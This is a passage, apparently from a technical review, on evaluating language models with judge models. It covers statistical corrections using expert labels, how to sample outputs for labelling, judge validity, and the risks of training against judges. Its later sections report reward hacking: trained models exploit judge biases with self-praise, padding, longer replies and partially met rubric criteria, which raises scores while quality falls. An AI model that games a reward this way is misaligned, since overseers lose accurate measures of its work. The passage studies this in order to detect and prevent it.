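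The comparison leaves out the simplest method, using the labels alone. With only 41 to 49 labels per pair of models, the ordinary formula gives an interval of about 23 to 26 points at the same confidence level. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, therefore seem to have added nothing. Their J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so there was little to gain from them.

The error-rate correction keeps one advantage. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the labels come from a set with a different pass rate, as long as the judge's error rates are the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that case. If the judge passes 88% of a second chatbot's replies with unchanged error rates, the true rate is about 87%, but prediction-powered inference gives 83% because it subtracts the five points estimated on the first chatbot. The tuned method is the better choice for an evaluator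 who can label some of each system's outputs. An evaluator who can't has to use the error-rate correction and assume that the judge's error rates are the same across systems, which can't be checked without labels.

In Fiedler's biology test, the tuned method, with separate labels for each model, was the only one to put Gemma ahead. But it overstated the lead, estimating it at 14.9 points with an interval of 6 to 24. The estimate was nearly the same with the other judge. When a judge is this weak, the tuned method relies mostly on the expert labels, so an unlucky draw of labelled questions is a likely cause of the overestimate.

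### Why agreement is a poor guide to savings

The strict judge from the earlier comparison agreed with the doctors on only 76% of replies, against 85% for the judge used here. But the strict judge's grades correlate better with the doctors' (ρ² is 0.32) because its errors all go in one direction. With its grades added, 200 doctors' labels give an estimate as precise as 293 labels would alone.

A judge can agree closely with the correct grades and still not reduce the number of expert labels needed. Suppose a system is right 97.4% of the time and a judge passes 97.4% of its outputs at random. The judge's grades will match the correct ones on 95% of outputs and have no average bias, but they save no expert labels because their correlation with the correct grades is zero. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%.

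When about half of the outputs pass and the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often, agreement does determine the saving. Judge grades can then do the following for a set of expert labels:

| Agreement with experts | 100 expert labels do the work of |
|---|---|
| 65% | 110 |
| 75% | 133 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 95% | 526 |

GDPval's judge model agrees with experts 65.7% of the time. If OpenAI combined its grades with a small expert sample, it would need about a tenth fewer expert comparisons, ignoring ties and assuming a win rate near 50%.

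### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many judge grades are added.

For example, suppose a system gets 80 of 100 questions right and the judge makes 20 mistakes in grading them. In the best case for the evaluator, all 20 mistakes are right answers marked wrong. The 60 answers the judge passes are then all right, but half of the 40 it fails are right too, so only an expert can settle those. In the worst case, the judge passes all 20 wrong answers along with the 80 right ones, so its grades provide no information about which answers are right.

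For the general argument, let b be the system's pass rate and r the chance that an output is good given the judge's verdict on it. Without the judge, the variance of an expert label is b(1 − b). Once the verdict is known, the variance left is the average of r(1 − r), so

1 − ρ² = average of r(1 − r) / (b(1 − b)).

Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system, the average of r(1 − r) is at least (1 − b)/2. Then 1 − ρ² is at least 1/(2b), so adding the judge's grades makes each expert label equivalent to at most 2b expert labels. This limit is 1.6 in the example and approaches 2 only as the system approaches perfection.

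The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Experts and judge both give a simple pass or fail.
- Experts label a random sample, and the correction doesn't use the content of the outputs to predict where the judge will be wrong.
- The estimate has to be unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are, so the evaluator can't borrow them from another system.
- The judge agrees with experts at least half the time, but no more often than the system passes.

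The last assumption compares grading an answer with producing one. These are about equally hard when the judge has to work out the answer itself, but a judge with a reference solution or a precise rubric can be far more accurate than the system. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, where ε is less than 1, the limit rises to 2/ε. A judge that makes one fifth as many mistakes could in principle make each expert label worth ten.

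The assumption fails in the medical example, where the judge makes 30 mistakes and the chatbot 40. The limit there is 2.7, but the actual gain is only 1.32, so the saving need not be large even when the assumption fails. The assumption also fails for many pairwise tests, because a system that wins half its comparisons has a "pass rate" of 50%, and most judges agree with people more often than that.

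In practice the gains were small even where the theorem didn't apply. On the multiple-choice exam, the gain exceeded the limit of two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, the gain with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. These models are old, but the limit depends on the gap between the judge and the system it grades, and that gap doesn't widen if both improve equally fast.

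Letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict helps somewhat. Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each system's answer, which consistently raised the savings. The savings factor rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. They prove a similar limit for probabilities under prediction-powered inference, so a more informative judge gets closer to the limit but does not remove it.

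The proof doesn't cover experts who give scores on a scale, where the saving still depends on the correlation. If the 0.74 between judge and physician in the chest-pain test is an ordinary linear correlation, each physician score combined with the judge's grades would be as informative as about 2.2 physician scores alone for estimating the average score.

### How many outputs experts should grade

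Evaluators can turn the variance formula round to plan a study. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts with n*, the number of labels that experts would need to provide without a judge. The judge grades all N outputs in the study, and the experts grade a random n of them. For the same precision,

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²).

Suppose n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. Experts need to label 65 outputs if the judge grades 2,000, and 93 if it grades 400. However many outputs the judge grades, n can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. For the judge in the medical example, with ρ² at 0.24, 2,000 grades reduce the number of expert labels needed only from 200 to 156.

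The evaluator has to guess ρ² from a pilot study, and a guess that is too high leads to collecting too few expert labels. If ρ² is 0.5 rather than 0.7, the 65 labels give the precision of 126 labels instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The formula also treats one expert's grade as the truth, so it doesn't account for disagreement between experts.

### Which outputs experts should grade

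A random sample is the safe default. Evaluators can sometimes do better by dividing the outputs into groups and having experts label more in the groups where the judge is less reliable. Reliability can vary widely even within one subject, as Kumar and colleagues found for empathy.

Kim's example has two groups of 500 outputs, with ρ² at 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match the precision of 200 expert labels, the best plan takes 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate takes about 101. A poor split adds many more labels than the best split saves, since taking 150 from the first group and 45 from the second requires 195 for the same precision. The largest saving Kim reports over equal-rate sampling is 12.9%, when ρ² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is barely 2%.

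Having experts check the outputs that the judge failed, or the ones it was unsure about, can give a badly wrong pass rate unless the grades are weighted. In the medical example, the doctors passed 10 of the 30 replies that the judge failed, so their pass rate on those replies was 33 points higher than the judge's. Adding 33 points to the judge's overall pass rate of 85% gives an impossible 118%.

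To correct for this, the evaluator divides each labelled difference by the probability that the output had of being chosen:

estimate = judge's average over all N outputs + (1/N) × sum of (expert − judge) / probability of being chosen.

Every output needs some chance of being selected for expert grading, or part of the set goes unchecked. The evaluator sets these probabilities, so the estimate stays valid even if the model judge is poor.

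Oversampling replies that the judge marked as failing improves a pass-rate estimate only slightly. In the medical example, the best plan takes 41 of the 200 labels from these replies, compared with the 30 expected in a random sample. This raises the effective sample size from 263 to 269 labels.

If the judge gives reliable probabilities, the evaluator can choose outputs for expert grading in proportion to √(s(1 − s)), where s is the judge's probability that an output is good. This makes an output at 0.5 a little over twice as likely to be chosen as one at 0.95. The method is risky if the judge is overconfident, because experts will rarely see its mistakes on outputs it scores near 0 or 1, and each mistake they do see will carry a large weight. Setting a minimum chance of selection for every output limits this risk.

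Unell and colleagues developed Metric Match, a method that selects outputs for estimating how well a judge agrees with experts rather than how well the system performs. With the same number of labels, its average error was 18.7% lower than that of random selection. In the main tests it picked the best of only 20 random subsets, so the selection itself takes little compute.

Unell and colleagues accepted possible bias in their estimate to get a smaller typical error. That trade is reasonable for deciding whether to develop a judge further. For a published score, evaluators should draw a random sample with known probabilities, because the intervals in this section depend on it.

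### Reporting a corrected score

Under Fiedler's reporting checklist, evaluators should state whether a score is corrected and by which method, where the labels came from, and what the interval covers. They should also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval, and, when comparing systems, the difference in J between them.

For the medical chatbot, a report could read: "The pass rate is 79.5% (95% interval 74.6–84.3%), estimated by tuned prediction-powered inference. Three doctors labelled 200 randomly chosen replies from this system. The judge model passed 84% of the other 9,800. Its sensitivity was 0.94 (0.90–0.98) and its specificity 0.50 (0.35–0.65)." The interval accounts for the random choice of replies but not for the possibility that all three doctors missed the same danger sign.

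## When a judge model is fitted to the wrong target

If evaluators correct a judge model's scores with expert labels, any mistake in those labels carries into the final score. The labels are also proxies. A doctor forms an opinion about how well a reply serves the target and records part of that opinion as a label, which the judge model's score then approximates.

Suppose a 25-year-old has stabbing chest pain, and a chatbot gives a confident, well-organized reply saying that the cause is almost certainly a pulled muscle. The judge's target should be whether the patient gets the right care in time.

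| Link | How it can break |
|---|---|
| Target to expert opinion | The doctor finds the reply convincing and overlooks that it never mentions breathlessness or a clot in the lung. |
| Expert opinion to recorded label | The doctor notices the omission, but the form only allows a choice between two replies and the other one is worse. The record shows a win. |
| Recorded label to judge score | The doctor records a fail. But most replies that passed had bullet points, so the judge model has come to favour bullet points and passes this reply. |

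Agreement with doctors' labels measures only how well a judge model reproduces those labels, which may be wrong. Suppose doctors correctly fail 40 of 200 replies but pass ten dangerous ones. A judge that copied the labels exactly would have 100% agreement and pass all ten. A judge that failed all 50 bad replies and passed the rest would have 95% agreement, so an evaluator who chose by agreement would pick the judge that passes dangerous replies.

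### Confident wording and missed errors

Tone alone can break the first link. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure. Crowd workers marked the errors in each output, and the researchers carefully checked 300 outputs themselves.

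| Wording | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. A judge model fitted to the crowd's labels would learn to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy.

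The researchers' own checks are an imperfect standard, and the percentages suggest they covered only about 50 to 60 outputs per style. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could therefore be due to chance. Hesitant outputs were also shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong. But chance can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive outputs. Doctors grading medical advice would probably catch more errors than crowd workers did, but the study didn't test this, and a doctor in a hurry may also rely on tone.

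### Ways of fitting a judge to labels

Evaluators can fit a judge model to expert labels by rewriting its prompt, adding graded examples to it, or fine-tuning the model. Researchers often call the result "human alignment", which *PromptOps* (2026) defines narrowly as agreement with human judgements on a particular task.

Automatic rewriting often made grading much worse in RAND's tests. Adding examples takes little work. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) drew its examples from 20 labelled samples and tested the judge on ten others. Agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but ten samples are too few to show that the judge had learned anything general. In TASTE, judge models learned shallow rules from examples.

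During fine-tuning, a judge model can learn patterns in the labels that nobody documented or noticed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which judge models had to find the step where an AI agent went wrong. The larger model was about 50% accurate before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning raised accuracy to nearly 100%. The researchers then changed where the agent's written reasoning stopped in the records, without moving the error. Accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points for the fine-tuned judges, but by 4.5 for the larger model without fine-tuning. The near-perfect scores had depended on where the reasoning stopped, which had nothing to do with the error.

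The cues in ordinary preference labels are often stylistic. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. They compared people's choices with those of four judge models fine-tuned on preference labels and three general models. Across all features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The general models chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

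The labels used for fine-tuning slightly favoured some of these features. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. The fine-tuned judges conflicted with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, so a slight preference in the labels may have become a strong one. They conflicted with people on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people in the test liked lists too. The judges would score well on an agreement check for those pairs, even if the list made the answer no more correct. Further fine-tuning on pairs in which the altered answer was labelled worse reduced the overall conflict only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

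When one doctor supplies most of the labels, the judge can also learn that doctor's habits, such as failing every reply that lacks an emergency number. Evaluators can detect this by fitting the judge to some experts' labels and testing it on other experts' labels.

### Whether fine-tuned judges generalise

Early fine-tuned judges did well on material like their training data and worse on other material. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concluded that they could not replace GPT-4 as general graders.

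Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) later tested how judges perform when the systems under evaluation improve, in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges on answers from weaker models, which solved 17–26% of a set of maths problems, and tested them on answers from stronger ones, which solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. All nine combinations of base model and training method did worse on the stronger models' answers.

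Part of that drop may have occurred because strong models' wrong answers are harder for any judge to spot. Comparing retrained judges with the old ones on the same answers gives cleaner evidence. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers always did better on those answers than judges trained on the weaker models' answers, by up to 7.6 percentage points. They also did nearly as well on the older answers, so they could replace the old judges with little loss in performance. Nearly all the judges did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training.

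More recent results also give little reason to assume that specialised judges are better. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that models trained for judging did not consistently beat general models across four benchmarks. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six judge models on errors by AI agents working with patient records. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, did worse than the general version of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

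### The best of 50 prompts

Even without any misleading cue, choosing the best-scoring of many judge prompts exaggerates how often the chosen prompt agrees with experts. Suppose 50 prompts each truly agree with experts 80% of the time, and all are tested on the same 100 labels. The standard error of each result is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest of the 50 results will on average be a little over two standard errors too high, at about 89%.

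The winning prompt should score 80%, give or take 8 points, on a held-out set of 100 new labels. Its first score was higher because of luck that is unlikely to recur.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the exaggeration when evaluators pick the highest score:

exaggeration = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the candidates. κ depends on the number of candidates and is about 2.25 for 50. In the example, h² is 0, so the exaggeration is 4 × 2.25 = 9 points.

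If the prompts' true agreement also varied, with a standard deviation of 4 points around 80%, h² would be 0.5 and σ about 5.7. The winning prompt would then appear to agree about 93% of the time but truly agree about 86%. Choosing among prompts would have raised true agreement by about six points, but the evaluators would need the held-out set to measure that gain.

Prompts for the same judge model tend to make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the exaggeration. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the exaggeration in the original example would be half as large, and the top-scoring prompt would appear to agree about 84–85% of the time. More labels also reduce the exaggeration. With 1,000 labels and independent errors, the top-scoring prompt would appear to agree about 83% of the time.

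A held-out set works only if evaluators don't use it to choose the judge's prompt. If they try all 50 prompts on it and keep the best, they repeat the original mistake. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, avoided this by adjusting the judge's prompt on 20 pairs of responses and freezing it before scoring the other 179 pairs once.

Checking a judge on held-out outputs can change which judge evaluators use. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers labelled 540 outputs and repeatedly revised a DeepSeek model's judge prompt to match the labels. DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.555 on the tuning sample to 0.350 on held-out outputs, while a Kimi model's stayed at about 0.71. The researchers chose Kimi. Some of DeepSeek's fall may be due to a different mix of outputs, because the researchers had used its initial scores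 to balance the tuning sample.

Evaluators should also choose the judge by the figure they plan to report. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested this by repeatedly splitting 515 work tasks in half, choosing among 32 judge configurations on one half and testing the chosen one on the other. When the configuration was chosen for how well it predicted which of two outputs workers preferred, its estimate of the share of outputs that workers accepted was off by 10.5 percentage points on average. Choosing the configuration with the smallest error in that share roughly halved the error and reduced accuracy on pairs by under two points.

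None of these checks reveals a flaw that the held-out labels share with the tuning labels. If the same doctors trusted confident replies in both sets, a judge that rewards confidence will do well on both. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025), which selects judges by agreement and cost, acknowledges that its method may worsen biases towards length or style.

### Criteria that change during grading

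Experts may not know what they want from a reply until they have read some. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this "criteria drift". They observed nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes several checks for each as short programs or judge prompts, and keeps the checks that best match the user's grades. In the main task, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to grade outputs as good or bad and build a set of checks.

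Five of the nine graders wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model produced. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. One of these two also gave bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

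If a judge model agrees better with people's grades after such changes, that doesn't show that the criteria improved. Adding a criterion for an unforeseen fault is probably an improvement. Relaxing "all" to "most" may correct a rule that was too strict, or may lower the requirement to what GPT-3.5 could meet. The study had no independent standard for deciding which, and its sample of nine people working for 40 minutes can't show whether criteria eventually stop changing. Shankar and colleagues suspect that they may not, because people revised the criteria in response to the particular outputs they saw.

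People can also move toward the judge's labels when they see them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers label the themes in quotes from community conversations. When workers had no help, 40% of GPT-4's labels were also chosen by a majority of the workers on the same quote. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, this overlap rose to 81–87%. GPT-4's measured F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels hadn't changed.

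Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have helped workers notice themes they would have missed. But an evaluator who saw only the agreement figure of 0.79 would conclude that GPT-4 was a good judge, even though much of that agreement came from showing workers its answers. Experts may resist suggestions better than crowd workers, but the study didn't test this.

To test whether new criteria are better or people have just adapted to the judge, evaluators can bring in doctors who have seen neither the earlier replies nor the judge's verdicts. Some grade a new sample, which includes replies with known dangerous errors, under the old criteria, and others grade it under the new ones. The new criteria are better if they help doctors catch more of those errors without failing more good replies. If only agreement with the judge rises, people have probably adapted to it.

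A judge can still be fitted to the wrong target when a model revises the grading criteria. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified rubrics without access to human labels. Five judge models then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not increase. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) warns that when a model family revises the rubric used to grade it, the rubric can absorb that family's standard.

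### The measurement critique and the reply

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted judge models before showing that these models measure the right thing. They question four common assumptions: that judge models can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, can safely take on more of the work, and save money once wider costs are included.

Researchers usually defend the first assumption by showing that a judge's scores correlate with human scores. Measurement theory calls this convergent validity, and it means little if the human scores are poor measures themselves. Chehbouni and colleagues want evidence of other kinds too:

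- content validity, meaning that the grade covers every relevant part of the target;
- discriminant validity, meaning that it doesn't also pick up something else;
- predictive validity, meaning that it predicts what a good measure of the target should predict.

Judges that call an unsafe text harmless because it contains an apology lack discriminant validity.

Studies that compare judge models with human graders often give the two different grading tasks. For SummEval, a widely used test of summaries, human graders looked at five summaries together and rated the fluency of each from 1 to 5. Later studies of judge models used scales of 1–3 or 1–100, or compared two summaries at a time, and one gave its judge no definition of fluency. So a correlation with the original ratings doesn't show that the judge and the people were measuring the same thing.

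Human grading fails some of the same tests, and Chehbouni and colleagues themselves describe two decades of vague and inconsistent human evaluation. In one check, Hosking and colleagues found a failure of discriminant validity among crowd workers, who marked an output written for a different request as less factual even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

This reply is persuasive when the alternative to a judge model is a hurried crowd worker. It is much weaker when the judge is fitted to that worker's labels, because the judge can reproduce the worker's errors and add its own. A fair comparison requires giving people and judge models the same cases with known answers.

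### Checks that reach past the labels

New experts can check the first two links if they had no part in writing the rubric or the labels. The most informative replies are those that both the original doctors and the judge model passed, because any mistake they share would be among them. The new experts need time to look things up and room to describe any problem in their own words. If they read 100 of these replies, chosen at random, and find none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous replies among them is probably below 3%. At a rate of 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no dangerous replies only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

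Planting errors in replies is a way to test a rubric without anyone first having to notice a fault in an ordinary reply. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert a single medical error into an otherwise unchanged reply, then graded both versions with the same rubric. They used 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and false reassurance. Both versions often got the same score under rubrics from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high barely changed the score.

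These rubrics missed errors that their writers hadn't anticipated. A separate test with paired right and wrong answers supports this explanation. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. However, some unchanged scores in the main test may have been fair. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of the planted errors and, in about a fifth of their reviews, judged that the error would not change the diagnosis or treatment.

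Evaluators should always grade the correct version too, as Ghafouri's study shows. It planted 416 errors in the work of AI agents, such as ordering a drug without the required blood test, and measured

discrimination = share of faulty versions flagged − share of correct versions flagged.

Judge models that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct versions. When an error left the answer unchanged, they flagged faulty versions no more often than correct ones. Reporting only the errors caught, and not the false alarms, would have made guessing look like partial success. Discrimination between faulty and correct versions reached 0.75 when the judges also saw the agent's actions and the data from the patient's record. Combining judge models with a rule-based checker that had the full record caught 97% of the errors, but the checker's rules closely matched the kinds of error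 planted, so it would probably catch fewer naturally occurring errors.

Planting errors is also cheaper than waiting for bad replies to turn up in a random sample. An evaluator can plant the 29 bad replies needed to test whether a judge catches at least 90% of tenfold overdoses, though the result applies only to that kind of error.

Harmless edits test for the opposite fault, where the judge changes a grade that should stay the same. Examples include writing a dose as 5.0 mg instead of 5 mg, or changing a patient's name. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) warns that a judge can score consistently and still be biased between demographic groups, so name changes are worth including.

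A judge that ignored everything would pass these tests, so evaluators also need to test changes that should alter the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the replies fixed. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma and 32.2% for Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but a few bad criteria can't explain so many unchanged verdicts.

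Real outcomes come closest to the target. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which criteria about users' trust predicted how many became customers, while criteria about technical capability did not. Sales are a poor target for medical advice, though, since a confidently wrong reply may win trust. A clinic could instead check whether patients told by a chatbot to stay home later needed emergency care. If one in 200 did, following 1,000 patients would yield about five cases, enough to reveal a gross failure but far too few to compare two similar judge models.

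## What happens when models are trained against a judge

Developers also use judge models in training, where the grades change what the chatbot writes next, unlike in evaluation. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several replies to a prompt and the judge scores each one. The training program then adjusts the chatbot to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of prompts, this becomes a search for whatever the judge scores highly. A judge accurate enough to measure a chatbot can still be unsafe to train against, because the search tends to find the rare replies that the judge overrates.

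Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

A model trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors (bias) but not its random errors (noise). For example, if the judge overrates replies in which the model praises its own work, the model can learn to include such praise. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the score this way without improving the replies.

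Suppose a judge correctly scores 99% of a medical chatbot's replies, whose true quality is spread evenly between 40 and 80. The other 1% list every illness that could cause the symptom and make the advice hard to find. Their true quality is 30, but the judge gives them 90. The judge's average error is only 0.6 points, and a sample of 200 expert labels would contain about two of the bad replies, so the judge would probably pass validation. The table shows what happens when the judge picks the best of several replies.

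| Replies to choose from | Chance of picking a bad list | Average judge score of the pick | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 10% | 78 | 72 |
| 100 | 63% | 86 | 48 |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 90 | 30 |

Using the judge to pick the best of ten replies improves true quality by 12 points, but choosing from 1,000 makes it 30 points worse than making no choice, even though the judge's score keeps rising.

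### Overoptimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in reward models, which learn from human comparisons to give each reply a single score. Human comparisons were too expensive to collect on the scale required, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of them. The team then optimised against the smaller models, both by picking the best of n replies and by reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and later fell. It followed these formulas:

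best of n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the model's replies have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The initial rate of improvement is α, and β sets how quickly the errors offset that improvement. With best of n, the gold score peaks when d is α / 2β and returns to its starting value when d is α / β. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and the formula correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

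Noise alone can't explain the fall if it is normally distributed and independent of quality. In that case, the share of a score's lead over the average that reflects true quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and noise has one of 5, quality accounts for 100 / 125, or 80%, of the variance in scores. A reply that scores 20 points above average is expected to be 16 points better than average, so choosing higher scores still improves quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer replies were always better in that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

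More comparisons delay the fall, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the greatest improvement a reward model can support grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises that maximum by only about 41%. Buying more labels of the same kind is therefore an expensive way to make a judge safe to train against.

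Both studies used a model in place of people, so neither covers mistakes in the human labels themselves.

### A weak and a strong training judge

A rubric states what a good reply contains, so it might seem harder to exploit than a reward model's single score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini (the weak judge) or GPT-OSS-120B (the strong judge). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the replies with the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

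Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. It then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models rejected / weight of all new credits.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
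| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise even when exploitation isn't growing. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 40 criteria at every check, while genuine new credits fall from 60 to 20 because the model has little left to learn. The rate would rise from 40% to 67% although the number of false credits at each check stayed the same. But two other results make exploitation the more likely explanation. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

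With the weak judge and medical prompts, the exploitation rate also rose by about 25 percentage points for larger models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Ordinary validation would have given little warning of the very large difference in how well GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B held up as judges in training. On about 3,200 expert labels in each subject, GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 76.3% in medicine and 74.5% in science, four to six points below GPT-OSS-120B's score of about 80%. The comparison is loose because the labels covered replies by GPT-4 models under other rubrics.

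Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort all 53,447 false credits by cause. They fell into three groups of similar size, illustrated here with chest pain:

- Partial credit (36%). The criterion requires questions about breathlessness and recent injury, and the reply asks only about breathlessness.
- Reading in what isn't there (35%). The criterion requires a warning about a clot in the lung, and the judge infers one from "get this checked soon".
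- Loose matching (29%). The criterion names a clot in the lung, and the judge accepts a mention of heart attack.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should prevent many errors in the first group, but it wouldn't help with the other two.

### When better judging doesn't help

Training against the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, led to a different failure. The same three panel models compared the trained medical model with the original on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them.

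| Quality, rated 1–7 without a rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6% was on criteria that rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13 points out of 100 to its score. The share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which lowered the score by 0.2 points. Replies almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and contained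 more false claims.

This explanation is plausible but rests on correlations, because the team didn't train a model on rubrics with more weight on avoidance. HealthBench provides some further support. Its rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoidance, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 when the team repeated the comparison on HealthBench's prompts. But the prompts also differed, and the model had trained on the original rubrics in both cases.

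The 78.4% also depends on the judges' instructions. The judges without a rubric were told to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate reply. Most doctors would probably agree with that standard, but it favours the original model. No doctors compared the two models' replies. The team trained only once in each setting, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

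### Missing criteria or bad addition

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same reversal in three training runs per setting but offers another explanation. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its score on physician-written HealthBench criteria specific to each case rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the benchmark's general criteria, also written by physicians and agreed on among them, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These include stating an emergency referral clearly. In answer to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both general criteria for the case.

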